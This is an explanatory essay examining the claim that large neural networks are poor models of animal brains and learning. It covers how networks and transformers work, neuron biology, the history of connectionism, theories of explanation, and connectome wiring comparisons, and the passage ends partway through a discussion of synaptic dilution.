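# The case against large neural networks as models of animal brains, especially of how animals learn

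## Artificial networks and animal brains: what each is made of

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units joined by connections of different strengths. It is also called a connectionist model, because its behaviour depends on the strengths of those connections and not on rules written by a programmer. Most of today's artificial intelligence, including the large language models behind chatbots, is built on such networks. The word "neural" comes from neurons, the nerve cells of animals, and suggests that a large network works roughly as a brain does.

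Many researchers think that large neural networks are poor models of animal brains. They object that brains are wired differently, that networks need far more training data than an animal could encounter in its life, and that animals do not learn the way engineers train networks. The dispute is about whether networks explain brains, and a network that writes excellent software can still be a poor model of a mouse's brain.

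### Units and layers

The smallest part of a network is the unit. It takes in several numbers and multiplies each by a weight, which is a number giving the strength of one connection. It adds up the results, along with one extra number called the bias, and passes the total through a nonlinear function (one whose graph is not a straight line). In symbols:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's the weights, b the bias and f the nonlinear function. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2024) works through a unit with inputs of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, and a bias of 0.5. The three products are 0.10, 0.18 and 0.09, and adding the bias gives 0.87. The function in this example is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), an S-shaped curve that maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. It turns 0.87 into about 0.70, which is the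 unit's only output. Perhaps the most common function in practice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which is simpler. It leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero.

Engineers arrange units in layers. In a feedforward network, the simplest arrangement, each unit typically receives the outputs of every unit in the previous layer, and no connections run backwards. The "deep" in "deep learning" means that the network has many layers. Without the nonlinear function, many layers could compute only what a single layer can, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

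A toy problem shows what an additional layer can do. The function "exclusive or" has the value 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit of the type then in use cannot compute it. Adding a middle layer of two units is enough. One unit adds the two inputs, and the other adds them and subtracts 1, with ReLU turning any negative result into zero. The output unit then subtracts twice the second result from the first. Inputs of 0 and 1 give 1 − 0 = 1, while inputs of 1 and 1 give 2 − 2 = 0. The weights in this example were chosen by hand, but in a working network they are set by training.

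### Training

Training begins with more or less random weights. The network computes an output for some input, and the training program measures how far that output is from the right answer. The program then changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This process repeats, one input after another, for a very large number of rounds.

Suppose the right answer for the unit above had been 1. Increasing its second weight from 0.3 to 0.4 raises the output from 0.705 to 0.717. The same increase in the third weight raises the output only to 0.707, because the input on that connection is so small. So the second weight gets the larger correction. Backpropagation computes how much each weight in every layer of a network contributed to the error. Researchers have long disputed whether brains do anything similar.

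In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, notes that network researchers and neuroscientists use the word "learning" differently. For network researchers, it means extracting statistical regularities from data and storing them in the network's weights and other adjustable numbers. For neuroscientists and psychologists, it means a long-lasting change in behaviour that results from experience. Zador also describes the classic forms of training. In supervised learning, each example comes with its correct label, such as a picture with the word "giraffe". In unsupervised learning, there are no labels, and the aim is to find whatever regularities the data contain. In reinforcement learning, the system acts and receives a reward signal that depends on how well the action worked.

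### Language models

A language model is a network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's 2026 draft, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. A chatbot produces every answer one token at a time, as the program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text.

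Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design from 2017. According to Jurafsky and Martin's 2025 draft, a transformer first turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of blocks, from 12 to 96 or more, each with an attention layer and a feedforward layer.

Attention moves information between words. For each token, the attention layer scores how well that token matches itself and every earlier one, converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and uses those shares as weights in a sum of the tokens' lists. In the unfinished sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", the word "it" could refer to the chicken (if the next words are "was too tired") or the road (if they are "was too wide"). The new list for "it" draws most heavily on the lists for "chicken" and "road". The feedforward layer then processes the list at each position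 separately, through a small network like those described above. After the last block, a final step converts the result into probabilities for the next token.

So a transformer has weights in two senses. It computes the attention shares afresh for every text and doesn't keep them afterwards. The stored weights, which determine how the network makes its comparisons, come from training and normally stay fixed while people use the model. A model can still adapt to material in its prompt without changing its stored weights. This is called in-context learning, and Jurafsky and Martin note that whatever the model picks up this way disappears when the conversation ends.

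Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The training program feeds the model an enormous amount of text, has it predict each token from the ones before, and adjusts the weights after each error. Jurafsky and Martin compare this to a guessing game that the mathematician Claude Shannon devised around 1950, in which a player guesses a passage letter by letter and is told the right answer after each mistake. Nobody has to label the data, because the next token in the text is the right answer.

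A pretrained model continues text well but follows instructions badly. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, one early model produced a similar request to explain the theory of gravity. Engineers therefore train the model further on examples of instructions with good responses, and then on comparisons between better and worse responses, so that it favours the better ones. The last stage is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The model writes out a whole solution and gets a reward if the answer is correct, and training shifts the weights so that rewarded solutions become more probable. The reward gives much less information than pretraining does, where the model gets the correct token at every step.

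### Neurons, synapses and connectomes

A neuron is a living cell. Branching fibres called dendrites collect most of its input and lead to the cell body. From there a single fibre, the axon, carries the output away, often splitting into many branches towards its end. Input signals push the voltage across the cell's membrane up or down. If the voltage climbs past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second and travels down the axon. A stronger input makes a typical neuron fire more often, but the spikes stay roughly the same size.

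A branch of the axon usually meets another neuron at a synapse, the junction through which one neuron influences the next. At most synapses in a mammal's brain, the arriving spike releases a chemical that crosses a tiny gap and changes the voltage of the receiving neuron. An excitatory synapse makes the receiving neuron more likely to fire, and an inhibitory one makes it less likely.

The artificial unit resembles a neuron. A synapse corresponds to a weight, which is positive for excitation and negative for inhibition. The summing of voltages corresponds to the weighted sum, and the threshold to the nonlinear function. Vassar's *Neural Networks* (2025), a set of lecture slides, introduces the artificial unit with this comparison and adds that neuroscientists believe changes in connection strength are a key part of how brains learn.

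Artificial units resemble neurons only loosely, however. The standard unit turns a set of numbers into one number and has no internal timing, whereas a neuron receives and sends pulses in continuous time, and their timing can matter. As a rule, a neuron in an animal either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them, while an artificial unit can have a positive weight to one neighbour and a negative weight to another, and training can reverse the sign of either weight.

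A connectome is a map of the neurons in all or part of a nervous system and the synapses between them. To make a detailed one, researchers usually cut the tissue into extremely thin slices, photograph these with an electron microscope and trace every fibre from slice to slice. The first nearly complete map, of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, appeared in 1986. A connectome shows which neurons connect and through how many synapses, but it does not by itself show how strong each synapse was or what the neurons were doing when the animal was alive. Artificial networks are far easier to study in this respect. Zador observes that a network's parameters specify it completely, and anyone who has them can run an exact copy.

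### A shared ancestry

In *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism*, Guest and Martin (2025) cite a history of connectionism that begins in the 1740s with David Hartley, who held that thinking rests on associations in the brain. They give the 1940s as a more conservative starting date.

The founding paper of that decade is Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943). They treated the neuron as a device that either fires or does not. In their model, it fires when a fixed number of its excitatory synapses are active at nearly the same moment, unless an inhibitory synapse is also active. They proved that networks of such neurons can carry out a large class of logical operations. As an example, they designed a small network that reproduces an illusion in which a cold object can feel hot if it touches the skin only for an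 instant. The neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio, in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025), described their work as, in a sense, the first artificial neural network.

McCulloch and Pitts assumed that the structure of the network never changes, so theirs was not a theory of learning. They knew that real nervous systems do change, but showed mathematically that any changing network can be replaced with a fixed one that behaves the same. They cautioned, "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation." Critics of today's networks make much the same distinction between matching what a brain does and explaining how it does it.

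In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed, in *The Organization of Behavior*, that when one neuron repeatedly helps to make another fire, the connection between them grows stronger. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, which Minneker (2026), in the lecture notes *Neural Networks*, calls the first neural architecture that could learn. Rosenblatt's rule changes the weights according to the error in the network's prediction, whereas Hebb's requires only that two neurons be active together, with no right answer to compare against. Engineering mostly followed Rosenblatt, while much of the neuroscience of learning built on Hebb, and a good part of the present disagreement comes from that split.

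Minsky and Papert's proof of 1969 helped turn researchers away from networks and towards symbolic AI, in which programmers write out explicit rules. Jurafsky and Martin date the dominance of symbolic approaches from about 1965 to the early 1990s. Networks began to make a comeback before that period ended. In 1986 backpropagation became widely known, and David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their research group published the two-volume *Parallel Distributed Processing*, which presented networks as models of human thought. The movement became known as connectionism.

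*Connectionist ideas and algorithms*, a survey from the years of the connectionist revival, shows what connectionists took from the brain. Neurons need thousandths of a second for each step, yet a person can interpret a visual scene in about a tenth of a second. That leaves time for only about a hundred steps in a row, so a great many neurons must work at once. The survey also says that most connectionist designs were meant to draw inspiration from known facts about the brain, not to duplicate it.

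Zador, writing in 2019, attributes the later growth of networks mainly to faster computers and larger data sets. He adds that modern networks need less hand-built structure, but considers them otherwise very similar to the networks of three decades earlier. Engineers invented the transformer for machine translation, but it soon became a general-purpose design and the basis of present language models.

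By then the two fields had largely separated. Duarte (2026), in *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI*, describes how building intelligent machines became a separate discipline, and judges that its networks' resemblance to the brain is now "mostly conceptual". David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist who spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs while holding a post at Stanford University, discusses these "divergent paths" and where they might still meet in an interview for The Transmitter, *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026). Jurafsky and Martin tell their students that networks are called neural "only for historical reasons". Zador went further in an interview with Middlebrooks (2024), *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI*, saying that transformers bear very little resemblance to anything he expects to find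 in a brain.

Neuroscience and AI have not completely separated. Duarte analysed citations between the two fields and found a narrow but growing connection. Neuroscientists mostly take tools from AI, and much of what AI researchers take from neuroscience is classical concepts.

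## The claim and what makes something a good model of a brain

In *Multi-State Neurons* (2025), Robert Worden of the Active Inference Institute in California briefly argues against large neural networks as models of human or animal brains. He sees a superficial likeness to the diffuse wiring of a fruit fly's brain, but little other anatomical resemblance. His main objection is that networks "require vastly more learning examples than any animal could experience in its lifetime", while an animal quickly learns the few things that matter most to it, such as how to recognise predators and food.

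As an argument, the claim has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A good model of a brain must resemble it in its wiring and in how it learns.
2. The wiring of large networks differs from that of brains.
3. Large networks need more examples than any animal meets in a lifetime.
4. Animals learn quickly and selectively, and large networks do not.

Therefore, large networks are poor models of brains, and especially of how animals learn.

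Worden argues for the last three premises but assumes the first. Without the first, the other three would only list differences between neural networks and brains, and every model differs from the thing it models.

Worden's paper is a single-author draft, marked version 0.5, and mainly proposes that one neuron can switch between many states. It re-analyses a published wiring map of the fly's brain and offers no new experiments. Worden also wrongly describes the training of neural networks as Hebbian, whereas engineers train today's large networks with backpropagation. This mistake weakens his explanation of why networks learn slowly, though they need enormous amounts of data whatever the reason.

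Other researchers hold versions of the same premises. In *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language*, Popescu-Belis (2026) calls language models "for now a poor model of the human language function". He finds no strong analogy between a transformer and a brain beyond simple units that pass activation along connections. He adds that children learn to talk through constant interaction with other speakers, while a language model learns mostly by completing texts. In the workshop report *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) judge that current AI models are not biologically, cognitively or developmentally plausible. They point out that animals learn on time scales from seconds to years, whereas a language model's weights stop changing after training. Zador (2019) argued that most animal behaviour comes from evolution rather than from learning on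 large sets of examples.

The objections about wiring and about learning are independent. If a good model must resemble a brain in both respects, a failure in either is enough to support the conclusion. Someone who thinks wiring is unimportant can still accept premises 3 and 4 and conclude that large networks are poor models of learning in particular. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether the first premise is true and on what counts as resemblance.

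### What a model can match

Suppose researchers want to model how monkeys recognise objects in pictures. The easiest thing to compare is task performance, meaning how many objects the monkey and the model each get right.

A more demanding test compares patterns of behaviour and error. Two systems that each get 10 pictures out of 100 wrong would share only about one error if their errors were unrelated. Sharing eight would suggest that they go wrong for similar reasons, or that those eight pictures are hard for anyone. Researchers can also check whether the model is slow on the pictures that slow the monkey down.

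They can then look inside the model. It matches brain activity if its units' activity predicts recordings from the monkey's neurons. It matches the mechanism if its parts correspond to parts of the brain and influence one another in the same way. It matches the course of learning if it acquires the same abilities in the same order, from similar experience and through similar changes.

Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022), in *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, defend networks as brain models, and they too test them separately against behaviour, brain activity and development. As an example of a developmental match, they report that networks trained to classify and caption pictures partly predict the order in which children learn words, even after allowing for how common each word is. But they warn that a system built quite unlike a brain can predict human behaviour or the activity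 of some brain areas, so they want agreement at several levels before anyone concludes that a network does something in a human-like way.

The first premise of Worden's argument concerns only mechanism and learning, so a network could match a monkey's scores, errors and recorded activity and still not meet the premise's standard.

### Marr's three levels

The best-known scheme for sorting out such comparisons comes from the neuroscientist David Marr. In *Vision* (1982), he distinguished three levels at which one can study a system that processes information. The computational level concerns what the system works out and why. The algorithmic level concerns how it represents the information and what steps it takes. The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps.

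At the computational level, a system that adds 47 and 38 is finding the total of two quantities, perhaps because a shopper wants to know what two items cost together. Any correct method must give 85, whichever number comes first.

At the algorithmic level, there are many ways to add 47 and 38. A child who has learned column addition adds 7 and 8, writes down 5, carries 1, and then adds 4, 3 and 1. A younger child may start at 47 and count up 38 steps. A calculator that works in binary represents the numbers as 101111 and 100110 and adds them column by column to get 1010101, which is 85. At the implementation level, the child uses neurons and the calculator uses transistors.

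The calculator is an excellent model of what the child computes. It is partly right as a model of the steps, because the calculator and the older child both carry, but the calculator uses a different notation and the younger child doesn't carry at all. It is useless as a model of the physical parts. The difference in method also leads to different mistakes, since a child who forgets to carry writes 75 and a working calculator never makes that error. Studying a calculator also can't show how children learn arithmetic, because the calculator never learned it.

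*On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (Guest and Martin, 2023) uses addition to distinguish a function from the mechanism that carries it out. A person can add in their head or with a calculator, and "this person can add" is true either way.

Worden thinks that connectionists have in effect rejected Marr's scheme by skipping the two upper levels, trying out networks of simplified neurons and seeing what works. Doerig and colleagues describe a more careful practice, in which a modeller chooses the network's architecture, its data, its training objective and the rule that changes its weights. Each choice can express a hypothesis about the brain, for instance that a certain visual area is organised for object recognition. Both descriptions probably fit some of the research. Doerig and colleagues concede that the early vision models came straight from engineering,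 which may have led researchers to test them on brain data without a well-formed hypothesis.

Researchers also disagree about which level networks belong to. In *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988), the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky placed connectionist models above the level of neurons and below the level of concepts and conscious rules. On that view a unit does not stand for a neuron, so a difference in wiring alone is not a defect. The view is no defence against premises 3 and 4, because how much experience a learner needs is a fact about behaviour, and a model of learning at any level should get it right.

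Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, doubt that Marr's middle level, the algorithm, always exists in a useful form. Marr's algorithms were short and intelligible, like column addition. Evolution may have produced brains that have no such simple algorithm linking neurons to behaviour. If so, critics cannot fault a network for lacking a readable algorithm, and its defenders cannot claim that it shares one with the brain.

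### How closely the parts must correspond

In 2011, the philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver proposed a strict test for whether a model explains a phenomenon. They held that the model's variables must correspond to identifiable parts, activities and organisation of the mechanism that produces the phenomenon, and that the mathematical dependencies among those variables must correspond to causal relations among the parts.

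A tide table shows why prediction alone did not satisfy them. A table compiled from past records can forecast high water accurately, though nothing in it corresponds to the moon's pull on the sea. Craver calls this kind of description a phenomenal model, as opposed to an explanatory one. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) applies the distinction to language models. Read strictly, the test supports Worden's position, since few parts of a transformer have an obvious counterpart in a brain.

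Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, disputes that explanation always requires such a mapping, and defends computational explanation as something distinct. Chirimuuta notes that supporters of the test meant it to replace the older idea of an independent computational level.

Cao and Yamins keep the test but ask how much detail it should cover. Experimenters, like modelers, leave things out. They usually record how often neurons fire, average the results over time or over repeated trials, and ignore most of the chemistry. The standard artificial unit is a formal version of that simplified description. Nobody expects a drug that acts on a brain to act on a network. The omitted details matter only if they affect the particular ability that the model is supposed to explain.

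To keep this from justifying any model at all, Cao and Yamins set two requirements. The model must run, meaning it must take new inputs of the kind the animal receives and produce the behaviour in question. A diagram with an arrow from "visual area" to "recognition" fails because nobody can show it a picture and get an answer.

The other requirement concerns how to match the model's units with an animal's neurons. No two monkeys have the same set of neurons, so researchers already need a way of comparing one monkey with another. For the higher visual areas, they often predict a neuron in monkey T from a weighted sum of neurons in the same area of monkey S:

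n_T(x) ≈ a₁n₁(x) + a₂n₂(x) + … + aₘnₘ(x)

Here x is a picture, n_T(x) is the response of the neuron in monkey T, n₁ to nₘ are the responses of the neurons in monkey S, and the a's are numbers that stay the same for every picture. Cao and Yamins allow only this kind of sum when the responses on the right come from a layer of a network. They don't ask the network to predict a monkey's neurons better than another monkey's neurons would.

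Some very successful networks fail these requirements. One type predicts the folded shape of a protein from its genetic sequence, but its layers don't correspond to anything in the cell that builds the protein or in the physics of folding. A network with a single enormous layer can approximate whatever a deep network computes, but it has no series of stages to match the successive areas of a monkey's visual system.

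Cao and Yamins conclude that certain image-recognition networks qualify as models of the pathway monkeys use to recognise objects, though they call the fit imperfect and think better models will probably need feedback connections. Their conclusion is about the quick recognition of pictures, and they acknowledge that many researchers consider the usual training methods biologically implausible. It therefore does little to support treating a language model as a model of a child. It does show that the demand for similar wiring is too crude unless critics specify which difference in wiring matters, and for which ability.

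Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, leave out much more detail. They grant that brains and networks can differ considerably in their circuits, learning rules and objectives. But they argue that both belong to one family because both adjust a vast number of connections to fit a vast amount of experience, without finding simple rules behind it. By their estimate, a cubic millimetre of human cortex, the brain's outer layer, contains about 300 million adjustable synapses. Such a system handles new cases well within the range of its past experience and badly outside it.

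A face-recognition network trained on 200 million pictures of 8 million people recognises faces better than humans do. A person knows only about 5,000 faces. Hasson and colleagues predict that the same network, trained on a few million pictures of 5,000 people, would perform more like a human.

Placing brains and networks in a family this broad may explain little. Guest and Martin observe that a deep network computes a nonlinear transformation of its input, and that saying the same of the brain is true but trivial. Hasson and colleagues avoid triviality to the extent that they make predictions that could turn out false, like the one about faces. But their view also depends on animals getting experience dense enough to fit, and according to premise 3, animals get less experience than the networks do.

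### What a match is evidence for

Guest and Martin reconstruct how researchers argue from a network that matches human data to a conclusion about the brain. The researchers reason that if a model correlates with human behaviour or brain activity, it does what humans do. This model correlates, so they conclude that it does what humans do.

They think the opening "if" statement is the wrong way round. A model that really captured how people do something should correlate with data from people. It doesn't follow that a model which correlates has captured how people do it. (Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. All dogs have four legs, but a four-legged animal may be a cat.)

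They illustrate this with two clocks that have identical faces, one run by clockwork and the other by a microchip. Both tell the time correctly. Someone who opened only the one with the microchip, and inferred from the matching faces that the other worked the same way, would be wrong.

Guest and Martin also find that researchers treat successes and failures differently. Engineers can alter a picture of a panda so slightly that people notice nothing, and a network will label it a gibbon. If a match proved that a network works as people do, a failure like this should count just as heavily against that claim. Researchers usually conclude instead that the network needs to be modified.

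The logical point is sound, but it has less force against scientists who treat a match as evidence and not as proof. How strong the evidence is depends on a comparison, which one can write as a ratio:

probability of the match if the mechanisms are the same ÷ probability of the match if they differ

For the two clocks, the ratio is close to 1. Any working clock shows the right time, so the agreement is almost no evidence about how the clocks work inside. Shared mistakes can be more informative. If both clocks ran slow in cold weather by the same unusual amount, a common mechanism would be more likely. Guest and Martin allow this kind of reasoning because they accept inference to the best explanation, but only where there are good explanations to choose from. They suspect that the field may not have any yet. They also grant that networks can be highly useful models.

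Doerig and colleagues defend the habit of repairing a network that fails. They draw on the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that scientists work within research programmes. Each programme has a core of assumptions that its members do not test directly and a surrounding belt of more specific hypotheses that they test and replace. When planets strayed from the paths that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws and looked for another cause, such as an unseen planet. Later, they found deviations that no such repair could explain, and physicists replaced Newton's theory with general relativity.

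Doerig and colleagues describe a research programme whose core is the view that neural networks are the best means of understanding how brains compute and learn. In their view, the mislabelled panda counts against one kind of network and points to something missing from it. They think the programme should be judged by whether it keeps producing new predictions that hold up, and they argue that it does, at least in the study of vision. After critics objected that animals do not learn from millions of labelled pictures, researchers trained networks without labels and found that these matched brain activity and behaviour at least as well as networks trained with labels. Critics also objected that real visual systems contain loops, and researchers who added loops to their networks got better matches in the later part of the neural response.

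This is a reasonable standard for deciding whether to keep building network models, but it is less suited to judging existing ones. A research programme can make progress even if every model it has produced so far is wrong, and Worden's claim is about networks that exist now. Someone could accept everything Doerig and colleagues say about progress and still call a current language model a poor model of a brain. The standard also risks letting supporters describe every failure as a guide to the next improvement. Lakatos's answer was that a programme degenerates when it stops making new predictions that succeed, though he set no deadline for abandoning it.

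Thompson argues in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* that much of the controversy over networks is a disagreement about what counts as progress in neuroscience. That seems right about this part of the dispute, because Kaplan and Craver ask what a given model explains, while Doerig and colleagues ask where a line of research is heading.

### The finished network and how it learned

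A trained network might be a good model of how an adult brain processes information without being a good model of how that brain learned to do so. A language model, for instance, could handle each word of a sentence much as an adult reader does, even though its pretraining was nothing like a childhood. Conversely, a small network that learned words in the same order as a child, from similar experience, might still process sentences very differently from an adult.

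In Marr's terms, reading and learning to read are separate abilities. For each, we can ask what it achieves, what steps it involves and what material carries them out. The philosophical paper *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* advises researchers to specify which aspect of the brain a model explains and which aspect of the model does the explaining. For adult reading, the explanatory aspect would be the network with its final weights, and for learning to read, it would be the training data and the way the weights changed.

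In work on vision, networks trained with labels and networks trained without them learned in quite different ways, yet both matched brain recordings fairly well. So a good match with an adult monkey's brain does not show how that brain came to be that way.

Still, the two questions are not completely independent. A learner trained on far more words than a child ever hears can rely on methods that would not work for the child, such as storing an enormous number of phrases. A very large difference in training is therefore a reason to suspect some difference in the result, but researchers still have to look for it.

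Doerig and colleagues say that nobody yet knows which aspects of training correspond to an animal's lifetime and which to the evolution of its species. If pretraining partly represents evolution, comparing it with one animal's lifetime omits the species' evolution, which is most of what should be counted for the animal.

A more defensible first premise would be that a good model of an ability must match the brain in the respects that produce that ability. This version no longer rules out every network whose wiring differs from a brain's, but premises 3 and 4 still count fully against the claim that a large network, together with its training, is a model of how animals learn.

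### A good model and a capable machine

None of these standards measures how useful or intelligent a network is. A model of a roundworm's nervous system could be perfect even though it could not write a sentence.

Fellous and colleagues treat understanding minds and improving people's lives as two goals for AI with different requirements. Popescu-Belis similarly argues that engineers have built chatbots that converse almost like people without learning much about how people use language, whereas someone who can build a clock understands how to measure time.

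Up to about 2014, the vision networks that scored best on engineering tests also tended to predict brain activity best. Doerig and colleagues report that this no longer holds for newer designs, and that agreement with the brain has steadily fallen by one measure that takes the order of the visual areas into account.

The distinction also weakens some of the critics' evidence. Worden lists false statements and failures of common sense among the drawbacks of large networks, and mentions drawings of hands with seven fingers, a familiar fault of earlier image generators. These are complaints about performance, and they are relevant to whether a network is a good model of a brain only where people or animals would not make similar mistakes. An engineer who fixes them with more training data has not made the network learn more like an animal.

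Predictions about capability have also quickly become outdated. In 2019 Zador wrote that networks could not approach a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense, and he doubted that scaling up existing methods would bring them close to natural intelligence. Large language models have long since passed a four-year-old in language and reasoning, and scaling contributed greatly to this. But Zador's other question, how an animal can do so much after so little experience, is still open, because a model that outscores the child did not learn to talk the way the child did.

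## How the wiring compares

Premise 2, that large networks are wired differently from brains, is the easiest part of the argument to check, because a complete map of an adult brain now exists. In 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published the connectome of a female fruit fly in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*. The fly's brain has roughly 100,000 neurons and 100 million synapses, which are enough for it to see, walk, find its way and form long-term memories.

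### A fly's brain and a transformer

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Network statistics of the whole-brain connectome of Drosophila*, worked out how the neurons on this map connect. The software that found the synapses sometimes made mistakes, so they counted a connection from one neuron to another only if it had at least five synapses. That left 127,978 neurons and 2,613,129 connections, with an average of 12.6 synapses per connection.

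The chance that one randomly chosen neuron connects to another is 0.000161, or about 1 in 6,200. Multiplying by the number of neurons gives the average number of partners:

0.000161 × 127,978 ≈ 20.6

The average fly neuron receives input from about 20 others and sends output to about 20. In a dense layer of a transformer, each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. That means 12,288 inputs for many of the units in OpenAI's GPT-3, described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020).

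Connection probability alone doesn't separate brains from artificial networks, because the same number of partners is a smaller share of a bigger network. The roundworm has only 302 neurons, so its connection probability is 0.0356, or 222 times the fly's, even though a worm neuron has only about 11 partners. A plain feedforward network with 100 layers of 10,000 units would have a probability of about 0.01, between the fly's and the worm's. The fly and the transformer do differ in the number of inputs per unit and in how the connections are arranged.

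Fly neurons mostly connect to their neighbours. Only 3% of pairs have branches within 0.05 millimetres of each other, but these pairs make 71% of all connections. A brain has to grow all its fibres and supply them with energy. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) randomly reassigned the connections of the fly's visual system, which substantially increased the total length of wiring. The units of a transformer have no comparable physical distances between them.

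The fly's brain is also full of loops. If neuron A connects to neuron B, the chance that B connects back to A is 0.138, which Lin and colleagues calculate is 858 times higher than in a random network of the same density. About 93.3% of the neurons belong to a single group in which each can reach every other by following connections in the direction signals travel. The shortest route between two neurons in this group takes 4.42 steps on average and never more than 13. In a transformer, signals move only forwards through the blocks, and the only loop is that each token it produces is fed back in as input.

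Lin and colleagues conclude from the short routes that the fly's brain is shallow compared with artificial networks. This comparison is rather loose. Activity in a brain with loops can pass through the same neurons many times, so the shortest route does not limit the number of processing steps. Transformers also have shortcuts. Each layer adds its result to the list of numbers it received, so information can bypass a layer almost unchanged.

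Every block of a transformer has the same layout but different weights, and each block applies its weights at every position in the text. The fly's visual system is just as repetitive. It consists of hundreds of nearly identical columns, one for each facet of the eye. The rest of the brain is more varied. Researchers divide the brain into 78 regions, which differ in their proportion of two-way connections. That proportion is especially high in the central complex, which the fly uses for navigation.

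A fly neuron generally either excites or inhibits all the neurons it connects to, depending mainly on the chemical it releases, whereas an artificial unit can have both positive and negative weights. When two fly neurons connect to each other, the most common pairing is an excitatory neuron with an inhibitory one. This pairing occurs more often than the numbers of each kind would predict, and pairs of excitatory neurons occur less often. Nothing in a transformer's design favours pairing excitatory units with inhibitory ones.

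A transformer's attention routes information differently for each text, and it has no obvious counterpart on the fly's wiring map. A fly does not grow new synapses from one glance to the next, although chemical signals can change which of its existing routes carry activity. Worden's description of large networks as static fits a transformer's stored weights much better than its attention.

### Mouse and human cortex

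A newer map covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fly, with more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. *Connectomes*, a review by Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), also describes a reconstruction of a zebrafish larva's whole brain. Nobody has yet mapped the whole brain of a mammal.

*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (MICrONS Consortium, 2025) mapped about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain, containing more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses. The researchers had recorded the activity of some 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse was alive. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (Ding et al., 2025) used these data and found that neurons with similar responses connect to each other more often than their positions alone would predict.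 Ding and colleagues found the same tendency in small artificial networks with loops, which they had trained on a simple classification task. Removing connections between similar units harmed those networks more than removing connections at random.

Shapson-Coe and colleagues (2024), in *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*, mapped a similar volume of human cortex removed during epilepsy surgery. The sample had about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses. Each neuron received thousands of weak connections and a few strong ones, with up to about 50 synapses from a single axon. A human neuron is therefore closer to a transformer's unit than to a fly's neuron in its number of inputs, so a critic who relies on the fly's sparse wiring can't assume that all brains share it.

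### Synapses and parameters

People often compare brains with language models by counting synapses in one and parameters in the other. A common estimate for the human brain is about 100 trillion synapses, but the true number is uncertain. Kyllmann and Keesey's upper figure, ten million times as many as the fly has, would make it about 1,000 trillion.

The leading laboratories generally do not publish the sizes of their best models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in 2025 with downloadable weights, has about one trillion parameters, and outside estimates for the largest closed models run to several trillion. Even a model with ten trillion parameters would have only a tenth as many as the lower estimate for human synapses. But Kimi K2 has about ten times as many parameters as a mouse has synapses, which number about 100 billion by Kyllmann and Keesey's ratios.

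Neither comparison is strong evidence of ability or likeness, because one synapse is not equivalent to one parameter. The average connection between two fly neurons has 12.6 synapses, which together do roughly the job of a single weight, so counting synapses exaggerates the number of weights. But a synapse is also more complicated than a stored number, because its effect depends on the receiving neuron's receptors, how reliably the sending neuron releases neurotransmitter, and recent activity. Kyllmann and Keesey therefore warn that synapse counts do not translate directly into functional weights.

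Parameters also differ from synapses in how they are used. A transformer reuses the same parameters at every position in a text, whereas a synapse carries signals only between the two neurons it joins. Some models, including Kimi K2, use only a small fraction of their parameters for any one token. The parameter count excludes the temporary weights that attention computes.

### Does dilution prevent computation?

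Worden's main anatomical argument concerns dilution. The dilution factor measures how much of a neuron's input comes from one particular neighbour:

input synapses from one input neuron ÷ input synapses from all input neurons

If 20 of a neuron's 1,000 input synapses come from one neighbour, the dilution factor for that neighbour is 2%. Using the fly data, Worden finds a median of 0.7% and a mean of 1.8%. He says even the top tenth reach only about 6%, but the 6.5% in his table is where the top tenth begins. He treats one input as the signal and all the others as noise, and concludes that the noise would probably drown out the signal.

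The problem gets worse when a signal loops back to the neuron where it began. Worden calculates that the average fly neuron belongs to 300 loops of three neurons, and that a signal returning through one of them makes up, on average, only about a hundred-thousandth of that neuron's input. Diagrams of brain circuits usually show two or three neurons controlling the next, and he doubts that such circuits could work as drawn. To solve this, he proposes that neurons temporarily switch off most of their synapses.

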